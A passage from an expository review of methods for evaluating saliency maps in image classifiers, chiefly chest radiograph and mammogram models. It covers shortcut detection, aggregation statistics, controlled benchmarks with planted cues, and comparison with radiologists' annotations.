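| Share of any one corner, over all images | 3% |

If each corner covers 4% of the image, a map that spread saliency evenly would give each corner 4% of the total. Averaging by position would make the corners look slightly less important than the rest of the image, even though the watermark dominates one map in five. Averaging by region name combines the watermark's scores wherever it appears, but the software has to be able to find it.

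Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups similar maps instead of averaging all of them. It computes the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, reduces their resolution and clusters them. A person then inspects the clusters. The method does not need named regions, and a pattern found in 20% of the images can form its own cluster, whereas averaging would obscure it.

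Hinns and Martens object that the clusters mainly reflect position. If one map's saliency is all in the top left corner and another's is all in the bottom right, the two don't overlap, even if both corners contain the same watermark. SpRAy would probably divide the watermarked images into four clusters, each with 5% of the dataset. A person could still recognise that the clusters belong together, but smaller clusters are easier to overlook. The clusters also don't show whether a pattern is a shortcut, so the person inspecting them has to judge.

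### Comparing three networks with OSCAR

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. A network can often predict a patient's sex from a chest radiograph, for example, and may use related features to predict disease if the two are associated in its training data. In the preprint by Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, a method called OSCAR looks for this kind of shortcut by comparing three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second, a reference network, learns the same task from data in which sex and disease are roughly unrelated. The third learns to predict sex. The method works as follows:

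1. The software divides every image into the same set of regions, using a grid, segments that follow the average edges in the dataset, or a brain atlas.
2. For each network, it calculates the mean saliency of each region and ranks the regions within each image.
3. It takes each region's median rank over all test images. The result is one rank profile per network.
4. It uses linear regression to remove whatever the reference network's profile predicts from the other two profiles, and correlates what remains.

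The result is a partial correlation. If r_AS is the correlation between the profiles of the audited network and the sex network, and r_AR and r_SR are their correlations with the reference network's profile, then

partial correlation = (r_AS − r_AR × r_SR) / √((1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_SR²))

If r_AS is 0.6 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.35/0.75 = 0.47. If r_AS is 0.25 instead, the partial correlation is zero, because the similarity to the reference network accounts for all the agreement.

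Achara and colleagues trained networks on deliberately biased data. In one set of 10,000 chest radiographs, all but 50 followed an artificial association between sex and fluid around the lungs. A set of face photographs had a similar association between gender and hair colour. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 on these two datasets, and 0.89 on brain scans with an association between sex and Alzheimer's disease. When they raised the share of counterexamples to 40%, the partial correlation fell towards zero for radiographs and became negative for faces. The ordinary correlation for radiographs hardly changed, so the reference network was needed to detect the difference.

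The researchers also used the results to reduce the weight of suspect regions inside the network. For a ResNet-50 trained on faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. Maps with the same values in shuffled positions left it at 21% on average. The effect on radiographs was much smaller, and accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one network but fell from 35% to 33% for another. OSCAR's regions were therefore useful for faces, but there is little evidence that they were useful for radiographs.

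A high partial correlation does not prove that the audited network uses a shortcut, because the reference network may have learned some of the same shortcut, and two networks can rank regions similarly while using different features inside them. OSCAR also reports how much each region contributes to the correlation. A region contributes positively if the audited network and the sex network both rank it higher, or both rank it lower, than the reference network's profile predicts. A bright area on the contribution map can therefore mark a region that both networks barely use.

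The significance test may also be too lenient. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and recalculates the correlation each time, which treats the regions as interchangeable even though neighbouring regions in a smooth map tend to have similar ranks. In a ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM map for these images starts as 49 values, fewer than the number of blocks in even the coarser grid, so many of the blocks do not provide independent information.

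OSCAR needs roughly aligned images, because it assumes that a region shows the same thing in every image. It also misses shortcuts that affect only a minority of images. If a region ranks first in 20% of the images and fiftieth in the rest, its median rank is 50.

The follow-up preprint *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the loss of minority patterns by keeping the ranks for each image separate. It calculates two contribution maps per image. The shortcut map shows where the audited network agrees with the sensitive-attribute network (the sex network in the example) after correcting for the reference network. The task map shows where the audited network agrees with the reference network after correcting for the sensitive-attribute network. The method then groups images with similar pairs of maps. K-means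 puts each image in one group, while non-negative matrix factorisation describes an image as a mixture of several patterns.

Across five datasets, Achara and colleagues found that a single dataset could contain several patterns with different error rates. A single map for the whole dataset would have merged them. But each correlation now depends on the maps for one image, so averaging no longer reduces the noise. The grouping still relies on grid positions, so a cue whose position varies between images would probably be split between groups, as in SpRAy.

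### When the mix of findings changes

Averages from two hospitals can be equal even if the scores for every finding have changed. Suppose a classifier flags two findings, A and B:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment for A | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Enrichment for B | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Share of flags that are for A | 50% | 75% |
| Average over all flags | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average of the two findings | 1.6 | 1.4 |

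Enrichment is 0.2 lower at the second hospital for both findings, but that hospital has more flags for A, the finding with higher enrichment. As a result, the average over all flags is the same at both hospitals. Giving each finding the same weight at both hospitals reveals the difference.

Chapagai and colleagues found a real example when they compared the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps for flagged findings at the NIH and Stanford. Over all flags, the median enrichment changed by only −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.028. The results for individual findings were different:

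| Finding | Flags at NIH | Flags at Stanford | Median at NIH | Median at Stanford | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 3,079 | 153 | 1.700 | 1.590 | −0.110 (−0.160 to −0.061) |
| Enlarged heart | 664 | 34 | 1.935 | 1.705 | −0.230 (−0.321 to −0.100) |
| Consolidation | 2,058 | 106 | 1.813 | 1.703 | −0.110 (−0.179 to −0.024) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 2,720 | 93 | 1.618 | 1.467 | −0.151 (−0.186 to −0.119) |
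| Lesion | 2,232 | 61 | 1.620 | 1.638 | 0.018 (−0.086 to 0.062) |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 1,393 | 26 | 1.512 | 1.318 | −0.193 (−0.325 to −0.133) |
| All flags | 19,537 | 480 | 1.601 | 1.592 | −0.010 (−0.042 to 0.028) |

Enrichment fell significantly from the NIH data to the Stanford data for five of the six findings, but the overall median hardly moved because the mix of findings had changed. Atelectasis and consolidation, which both have above-average enrichment, made up 26% of the flags at the NIH and 54% at Stanford. Infiltration, which has a low median of 1.441, made up 22% of the flags at the NIH but has no label in the Stanford data.

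Using the Stanford mix for both hospitals gives a rough correction. Weighted by the Stanford flag counts, the six NIH medians average 1.705 and the six Stanford medians average 1.591, a fall of about 0.11. (An average of medians is not the same as the median of all flags, so this figure is approximate.)

A change in the mix of findings can also shift the overall median when most individual findings show no such shift. The vision transformer's overall median rose from 0.993 at the NIH to 1.196 at Stanford. Of the six findings, only lesions rose significantly, and atelectasis fell by a small but significant amount. The same correction reduces the overall rise from 0.203 to about 0.02. Infiltration again explains much of the difference, since it made up 24% of the transformer's flags at the NIH and had a median of only 0.576.

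In Hanoi, the DenseNet's overall median fell by 0.011, while enrichment fell significantly for four of ten findings and rose significantly for none. For the transformer, enrichment fell for four findings and rose for two.

The falls in enrichment within findings may have occurred because the chest filled more of the image, even if saliency did not move away from the chest. For the enlarged heart finding, an increase in coverage from 52% to 59% would produce the whole fall if all the saliency stayed inside the chest region. Chapagai and colleagues do not report coverage by hospital, so readers cannot rule this out. A shift in enrichment also does not by itself show that the classifier has become less accurate.

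An average over all flags describes the maps that hospital staff would typically see, while an average with a fixed mix of findings is better for testing whether the maps for the same findings have changed. One way to fix the mix is to average each finding separately and give every finding equal weight, but this makes the result more sensitive to rare findings. At Stanford, the 26 pneumothorax flags would count as much as the 153 atelectasis flags.

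### Sampling uncertainty

The number of scores in a study can exaggerate how much independent evidence it has. The NIH test set contains 21,834 radiographs but only 6,161 patients, and several radiographs of the same person tend to produce similar maps. Suppose a study has 100 patients with four radiographs each, and scores from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The number of independent radiographs that would give the same precision is

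400 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 160

Treating all 400 as independent would make the confidence interval about 37% too narrow.

Several boxes on one radiograph cause the same problem. In the Hanoi data, Chapagai and colleagues merged boxes for the same finding, which reduced 1,660 boxes to 1,243 pairs of a radiograph and a finding. These pairs came from only 774 radiographs, so they were still not independent. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the data many times and recalculating the result each time. They sampled whole patients to keep each patient's scores together. The Hanoi data have no patient identifiers, so the researchers had to treat each radiograph in that dataset as a separate patient.

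Testing many findings also increases the risk of false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real differences, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Chapagai and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. An adjusted value may not be lower than the one before it. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, the correction raised the p-value for consolidation from 0.003 to 0.023, which is still significant.

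The significance test assumes that the flags are independent, and the correction does not make them so. For pleural thickening in Hanoi, the adjusted p-value was 0.029, but the bootstrap interval for the change in the median ran from −0.146 to 0.016, which includes zero. The two can disagree in borderline cases because the test assumes independence and compares whole distributions, while the interval concerns only the median. The count of four findings with significant falls includes pleural thickening.

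Small samples leave wide margins of error even without these complications. Obaid and colleagues' count of 29 out of 34 mammograms is 85%. They give no confidence interval, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 70% to 94%. That interval covers the uncertainty from having only 34 patients, but not errors in the outlines of the masses. A segmentation network drew those outlines, and nobody could check them against expert outlines for these patients.

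Obaid and colleagues also give no chance level. It depends on how tightly the software cropped each image around the mass. An elliptical mass fills most of the smallest box around it, so if the crops were that tight, a map with evenly spread saliency would have most of it inside the mass in all 34 cases.

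## Tests in which the relevant evidence is known

In most datasets nobody knows which pixels a classifier relies on, so a low regional score can mean that the map is wrong or that the classifier uses the wrong evidence. Researchers can separate these explanations by building a dataset with the information about the label in a region they choose. They check that the trained classifier depends on that information, then see whether the saliency falls in that region.

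The check is necessary because a network may ignore a cue that would have worked. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance directly. They took images that a network did not assign to class j, added a cue that had accompanied class j in training, and counted how often the prediction changed to j:

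spurious score = P(prediction with the cue is j, given that the prediction without it is not j)

If adding a hospital tag changes 180 of 200 predictions in this way, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

### Questions about known objects

Arras and colleagues proposed relevance mass accuracy and rank accuracy for CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of 10,000 computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders at random positions on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, and picks one of 28 answers. Software generates both the scene and the question, so it can also produce a reference mask outlining the object that the question is about. The mask changes with the question,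 so a map that always highlights the most prominent object will score badly.

The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or locating objects. Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which combines the question with pairs of locations in the image. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored only the maps for correct answers. The table gives the averages for six of the methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

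| Method | Mass share on the target object | Rank accuracy for the target object | Mass share on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Guided Backpropagation does surprisingly well for a method that can produce convincing maps from a network with random weights. About 80% of the saliency it put on objects was on the right one (0.58 out of 0.72), whereas an edge detector would highlight every object. For Grad-CAM, which passes the random-weights test, the figure is about 28%. Arras and colleagues suspect that tests with random weights are too far removed from real predictions to rank explanation methods.

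However, the comparison puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The Relation Network does not end in global average pooling and a single linear layer, so Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to be exact. The treatment of colour channels also favours the other methods. Squaring the values in the three channels and adding them up generally gave the best mass shares, because it makes a map look more concentrated. In the earlier 100-pixel example, squaring raises the lesion's share from 25% to 69%. Grad-CAM produces a single channel, so Arras and colleagues did not square its values. Rank accuracy is less sensitive to this difference, and on that measure Grad-CAM still comes last, but by a smaller margin. When the target object is large, Grad-CAM's mass share rises to 0.29 and its rank accuracy to 0.55.

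The result for integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline image. Its mass share was 0.27 with the usual black baseline and 0.71 with a baseline of the dataset's average colour, which is grey because the backgrounds are grey. Pixels that match the baseline get no saliency, so a grey baseline leaves little saliency on a grey background, whether or not the network uses the background. This probably explains much of the 97% on objects.

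The benchmark assumes that a network answering a question about an object relies mainly on that object. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which could help the network recognise shapes. They therefore repeated the test with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object. The mass share was 0.87 for layer-wise relevance propagation and still 0.09 for Grad-CAM, so shadows are unlikely to explain the gap. But this check uses the maps themselves to support the masks, and they did not alter the objects to confirm which ones the network depended on.

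Some of the saliency outside the target may also be correct. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, the mass share for layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 0.85 to 0.90. They suggest that a less confident answer may depend on several candidate objects, in which case an accurate map would highlight more than one.

Complex questions have no single obvious mask. For a question about how many objects are to the left of a grey cube, the relevant region could be the cube, the objects on its left, or both. Arras and colleagues made several masks, each containing the one before it. They excluded counting questions from the scores because the network answered them less reliably. On the remaining questions, the mass share for layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 0.82 for the narrowest mask to 0.91 for the widest one that still depended on the question.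 Enlarging a mask can't lower its share, so the increase doesn't show that the wider mask better describes what the network used.

### A ball beside every cat

In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) built two datasets of photographs, each containing a shortcut. In the first, they added a ball to every picture of a cat, at a random position that did not overlap the cat, and left the pictures of dogs unchanged. In the second, which had five kinds of fruit, they placed apples only in front of apple trees and the other fruits on varied backgrounds. They trained two types of network on each dataset and on a version of each without the shortcut. The table gives the accuracy of all eight networks.

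| Dataset | Network | Trained with the shortcut? | Accuracy on images with the shortcut | Accuracy on images without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | EfficientNet | Yes | 99% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | EfficientNet | No | 97% | 97% |
| Cats and dogs | MobileNet | Yes | 97% | 80% |
| Cats and dogs | MobileNet | No | 86% | 89% |
| Fruits | EfficientNet | Yes | 97% | 77% |
| Fruits | EfficientNet | No | 82% | 90% |
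| Fruits | MobileNet | Yes | 98% | 77% |
| Fruits | MobileNet | No | 95% | 96% |

All four networks trained with a shortcut became much less accurate without it, which confirms that they had learned it, but they had also learned other things. If half the test images show cats and EfficientNet still recognised every dog, its 74% accuracy means it recognised about half of the cats without a ball. An accurate map for this network would therefore not necessarily put all the saliency on the ball.

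Schaaf and colleagues then calculated the mass share inside boxes around the cat, the dog and the ball, using Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a variant without gradients), integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. In the networks trained without the shortcut, the cat's share was between 0.7 and 0.9 and the ball's was at most about 0.1. In the networks trained with it, the cat's share fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 and the ball's rose to between 0.3 and 0.8. The shift was larger in EfficientNet, which also lost more accuracy when the ball was missing. In the fruit dataset, the apple's share fell by about 50 percentage points in EfficientNet.

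These results support the regional score. All four methods detected a shift from the cat to the ball, and because the ball's position varied, a preference for one part of the image cannot explain the shift. But the researchers knew to look for a ball and had a network without the shortcut for comparison. A hospital that buys a classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for and has no such network.

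The results for dogs are less reassuring, because about as much saliency fell on the dog whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. Schaaf and colleagues also replaced the most salient patches with random pixels and measured the average fall in the network's output. For the EfficientNet trained with the shortcut, using integrated gradients, the output fell by 0.72 for cats but by 0.00 for dogs. Replacing randomly chosen patches lowered the output for dogs by 0.04. The network seems to have treated "dog" as the default answer when there was no ball, even though the high mass share on the dog suggested that it recognised dogs by their appearance.

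The same thing happened in reverse in the networks trained without the shortcut. The cats had a mass share of 0.7 to 0.9, but replacing the salient patches lowered the output for cats by at most 0.05, compared with 0.18 to 0.50 for dogs. A classifier with two classes can recognise one mainly by the absence of the other, and there is no clear place to mark that absence on a map of positive evidence.

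### Watermarks that barely change accuracy

A shortcut in every training image of a class is easier to find than one in a few of them. Hinns and Martens tested how common a shortcut has to be before their Segment Attribution Tables detect it. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs and trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, one for each proportion of watermarked zebras. The watermarks varied in text but had the same colour and size. They then tested all the networks on the same photographs, with and without watermarks.

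One study used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate maps for watermarked test images, then ranked 12 segments, including the watermark, by mean saliency. The watermark's influence was clear once at least 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy hardly depended on the watermark until the proportion passed 25%. Above that, the gap in accuracy between test images with and without watermarks grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At the upper end, the network classified every unmarked animal as a horse, so its accuracy was 50% without watermarks and 100% with them.

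Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables can reveal a shortcut that accuracy misses. The differences between networks support this, because the test images were the same and only the training data changed. If the watermark had attracted saliency only because it was conspicuous, it should have ranked about equally high for every network.

The accuracy test is not very sensitive, because a watermark cannot improve the prediction for a zebra that the network already recognises. A network could therefore respond strongly to watermarks and show almost no gap in accuracy. A better test of reliance at low proportions would be to add watermarks to horses and count how many the network then classifies as zebras, as in the spurious score. Without that test, the evidence that the networks had learned the shortcut at 15% comes mainly from the maps that the experiment was supposed to test.

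The watermark's average rank is also a poor measure of how much the network depends on it. The rank was already about 2.3 when the gap in accuracy was 3.6 points, and it improved only to about 1.5 when the gap reached 50 points. A segment ranked near the top may therefore decide every prediction or hardly any.

Hinns and Martens also used an existing dataset of six human actions, in which each action has a typical setting in the training images, such as rock walls for climbers and underwater scenes for divers. The test images show the same actions in other settings. The researchers trained one network on the original training images and another on a mixture that included some of the test images, then compared the two networks' tables for climbing, diving and fishing. In the second network, the person had more saliency for all three actions, and segments such as rock and water generally had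 less. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables.

This is weaker evidence than the watermark experiment. The second network also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, so more than the setting changed. It is also unclear how much weight rock should get. Rock is real evidence of climbing, even in a dataset where it is too common, so a good classifier might reasonably use it to some extent.

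### Cues that nobody has named

In all these experiments, the evaluator knew which region to measure. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help someone who does not know what the cue is. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class, using radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For each cue, they compared a network that relied on it with a normal network.

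They scored the maps with the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. The table gives the results for the tag. Each range covers four gradient methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, compared with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
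| Normal network shown the tag, compared with the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Both networks, on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the plain gradients of the normal network were closer to the ideal map than those of the network that used the tag (0.76 compared with 0.71). A high score on a suspected shortcut is therefore weak evidence unless a network known not to use the shortcut scores lower. The normal networks may still have used the tag to some extent, since the spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

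*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared maps between pairs of networks and pairs of images, which required knowing only in which network or image a feature mattered more. Some methods were more likely than others to credit features that did not matter. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modified datasets to control which features a model had to use, and found several deficiencies in saliency maps. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou, Booth and colleagues also found the maps ineffective for cues that people cannot readily see.

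Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that the maps give no clear warning when the images do not contain the tag, but the figures alone don't settle this. By their rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike, and most of the values for hands and knees are in that range. So the maps did differ, but maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much.

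The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. For the network that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants knew about the possible cues. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. The median was 2 only among participants who knew about the cues and used TCAV, a tool that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user has defined.

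Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps can contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people cannot see it. For each of three cues planted in simple computer-generated images, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell, from a single map, which kind of network had produced it. Guessing would be right half the time. With integrated gradients maps from networks it had not seen before, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate when the image had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class.

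They also criticised the similarity index. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct map, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found values close to zero for pairs of random images, so the index evidently depends heavily on the kind of image.

The reply does not justify using regional scores. The classifier required maps from 140 networks whose reliance on the cue was already known, and nobody has such a collection for the unknown shortcuts at a real hospital. The classifier could also use any pattern in the map, whereas a regional score is only the sum of the saliency in a region. If the tag is absent from the image, no region can be chosen to measure saliency on it.

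Regions defined by anatomy can still help reveal some unknown cues. If a classifier relies on a tag in the corner of chest radiographs, an accurate saliency map should give the chest a smaller share of the saliency, even if nobody outlined the tag, provided that some of the images contain one. Reliance on a chest tube would not lower the chest's share, because the tube lies inside the region.

### Two regions with the same evidence

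Controlled tests usually assume that a good classifier will use the region containing the information. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) gives a counterexample in which every image consists of two identical copies of a smaller picture, side by side. A classifier that uses only the left copy makes the same predictions as one that uses only the right, but their correct saliency maps do not overlap.

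Intermediate cases are possible too. Let s_left and s_right be the scores that the same network would compute from each copy, and let the final score be

z = a × s_left + (1 − a) × s_right

The copies are identical, so s_left equals s_right and the score z is the same for every value of a. But the left half contributes a fraction a of that score, so its correct mass share is 90% if a is 0.9 and 20% if a is 0.2. Classifiers with different values of a can't be told apart by their predictions on these images, but covering one half would show the difference.

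Żołna and colleagues call this an extreme case and think it unlikely that two equally good classifiers would use entirely separate pixels in ordinary images. But partial redundancy is common. When both lungs contain fluid, either one may be enough for the diagnosis. In the ball experiment, both the cat and the ball identify the class, so the researchers had to remove the ball to find out whether the network used it.

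Their own method looks for all the evidence that any classifier could use. They train one network to cover the useful parts of an image while a series of changing classifiers tries to recognise what remains. Using many classifiers instead of a single fixed one reduced the localisation error (the percentage of images in which the predicted box did not match the object) from 53.5% to 36.1%. The improvement came from making the map depend less on any particular classifier, which also makes the map worse evidence about what one classifier does.

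### A useful region with no information about the label

A classifier can also make better predictions by using a region that contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a region or measurement a suppressor variable, because it helps remove noise from another measurement.

Suppose the label s is +1 for disease and −1 for health, and an image has two regions with brightness

x₁ = s + n

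x₂ = n

where n is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, such as variation in the exposure of the whole image. The second region has the same distribution in healthy and diseased patients, so a classifier that uses only x₂ can do no better than guess. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 69% of the time. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a classifier that subtracts the second region from the first is always right.

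This rule is linear, so the first region contributes exactly x₁ and the second contributes exactly −x₂. The table shows two patients with the disease whose images differ only in the noise.

| Noise | Contribution of region 1 | Contribution of region 2 | Share of region 2, positive values only | Share of region 2, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | −2 | 0% | 40% |
| −2 | −1 | +2 | 100% | 67% |

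The diagnosis and the classifier are the same in both cases, and the classifier's score is always 1. But in a map of positive values, region 2, which has no label information, has none of the saliency in the first case and all of it in the second. An evaluator who used region 1 as the reference mask would give the second map a score of zero and might conclude that the classifier relied on a shortcut, when it was actually using region 2 to correct for exposure and would make more mistakes without it.

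Saliency outside the expected region therefore doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is using a shortcut, but it can still be harmful. If the noise in the two regions is unrelated at another hospital, subtracting x₂ adds noise instead of removing it. Accuracy there falls to 64%, compared with 69% for a classifier that uses only x₁. The classifier produces the same kind of map at both hospitals, even though relying on region 2 helps at the first and hurts at the second.

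CLEVR-XAI may have a mild version of this problem. The lighting in its scenes varies, so a network could use the grey background to judge how light affects an object's colour, although the background does not reveal the answer by itself and Arras and colleagues describe it as uninformative.

### What a controlled test can rule out

Arras and colleagues defend controlled tests but accept that in many cases there is probably no perfect reference mask. They consider their benchmark more trustworthy than earlier evaluations, partly because it uses the original network and unaltered images. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing new explanation methods against known evidence before anyone relies on them.

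The argument is strongest when an experiment shows that the network uses no other evidence. The most extreme horse and zebra network classified every animal with a watermark as a zebra and every animal without one as a horse. The test without watermarks shows that it did not use the stripes, although they were available. A map that attributed the network's "zebra" predictions to the stripes would be wrong, and neither redundancy nor suppression could justify it. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because a method that highlights any conspicuous text would also pass.

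A failure is also evidence only against the method as the researchers used it. On CLEVR-XAI, integrated gradients would have looked poor with a black baseline and good with a grey one. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI, but in the experiment with the ball it often had the highest mass share of the four methods, though its rank accuracy was consistently low. Changing the network, the settings or the statistic can reverse whether a method appears to work, so a controlled test is most useful when all three match the study whose maps are being assessed.

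## Comparison with expert annotation

Researchers cannot plant evidence in scans of real patients, so they usually compare saliency maps with regions that experts have marked. These marks are a less certain reference than a planted cue, partly because experts draw borders differently.

### How experts mark images

Each box in the NIH collection comes from one radiologist, who already knew the software's label for the finding, and that label could be wrong. Qiu cites a review of about 700 images from this collection and one other, in which the NIH labels were mostly 10 to 30 percentage points less reliable than their documentation claimed. Because only one radiologist drew each box, nobody can measure how much a second radiologist's box would have differed.

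Pixel outlines follow the shape of a finding more closely. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) introduced CheXlocalize, a dataset of such outlines for radiographs from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set for comparison. Both groups knew from the labels which findings were present. The comparison group also marked the most representative point of each finding, such as the centre of an enlarged heart.

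Comparing outlines and comparing points can give opposite results. In one radiograph, the area marked by a saliency map had an IoU of 0.078 with the reference outline, but the map's highest point fell inside that outline. In another, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682 with the reference, but the representative point fell outside it.

The two groups of radiologists also drew outlines of different sizes, although they had the same instructions. Qiu compared 1,294 findings that both groups had marked. The comparison group's area was typically 0.682 times the reference group's (the match with the IoU above is a coincidence), and it was larger in only 14.7% of cases. This difference in size alone limits the IoU of a typical pair to 0.68, even if both groups agree about where the disease is.

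In some studies, several experts agree on one mark. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, had three breast radiologists agree on boxes around cancers in mammograms, using pathology reports and clinical notes as a guide. The reports make the boxes more likely to contain real cancer, but they may also have led the radiologists to mark cancers barely visible in the image, where a classifier has little to find. The radiologists did not draw separate boxes first, so the study has no measure of how much they disagreed.

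### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Saporta and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on ten findings, using ensembles of 30 networks. They used Otsu's threshold to mark an area in each map and also recorded the map's highest-valued point. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 generally did best, so they compared it with the radiologists in the comparison group.

In the July 2022 version of the preprint, Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists' (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower. These figures cover only radiographs in which the classifier correctly detected the finding. This avoids penalising maps for findings the classifier missed, but it also leaves out the classifier's hardest cases.

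Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. Its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding. Consolidation often has a vague border, so the two groups of radiologists may have drawn it differently, which would lower the human score without making the map more accurate.

According to the preprint, the gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places at once. The summary of the journal version, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), mentions only small size and complex shape. Both versions report that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the classifier was more confident.

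### Later results on radiographs and mammograms

Chapagai and colleagues (2026) reported hit rates for 520 of the CheXlocalize findings. The rates were 57.5% for the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps, 38.1% for the vision transformer's maps and 88.8% for the radiologists' points. The study therefore confirms the earlier gap between maps and radiologists for new classifiers, but it does not test a new group of experts.

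The researchers also scored every annotated finding at all three sites:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of mark | Boxes | Pixel outlines | Boxes |
| Annotated findings | 191 | 827 | 1,243 |
| DenseNet hit rate | 48.7% | 54.1% | 32.7% |
| Transformer hit rate | 18.8% | 36.8% | 22.4% |

Both classifiers had their highest hit rates on the Stanford outlines, even though boxes are easier to hit than outlines. Differences in the mix of findings between the datasets probably explain part of this. The DenseNet maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening in Hanoi.

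When Chapagai and colleagues counted only the findings that each classifier had flagged, the hit rate at Stanford rose from 54.1% to 68.7% for the DenseNet but fell from 36.8% to 15.1% for the transformer. A map should point to the disease more often when the classifier has detected it, so the transformer's drop is further evidence that Grad-CAM explains this network poorly.

Cerekci and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on mammograms from 748 women, about half of whom had breast cancer. The network was 80% accurate and detected 69% of the cancers. With Grad-CAM, the saliency map's highest point was on or near a cancer in 41% of cases. With two variants, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, the figures were 30% and 35%. Counting only the cancers that the network had detected raised these figures by at most one percentage point.

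These scores are low even though a point counted as a hit if it lay within 15 pixels of the box, which roughly triples the target area for a box of 40 by 40 pixels. But the network's design may have lowered the scores. The network received two views of the same breast, one from above and one from the side, as two channels of a single image. A standard ResNet-50 mixes its channels in the first layer, so Grad-CAM would produce one map for both views. If the cancer appears in a different place in each view, the map's peak cannot hit both.

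The study also does not show which of the three methods is best. The differences between them were not significant, but the researchers used a test meant for separate groups of patients, although all three methods explained the same images. Using such a test on results from the same images can miss a consistent difference between the methods.

### Moving the predicted box

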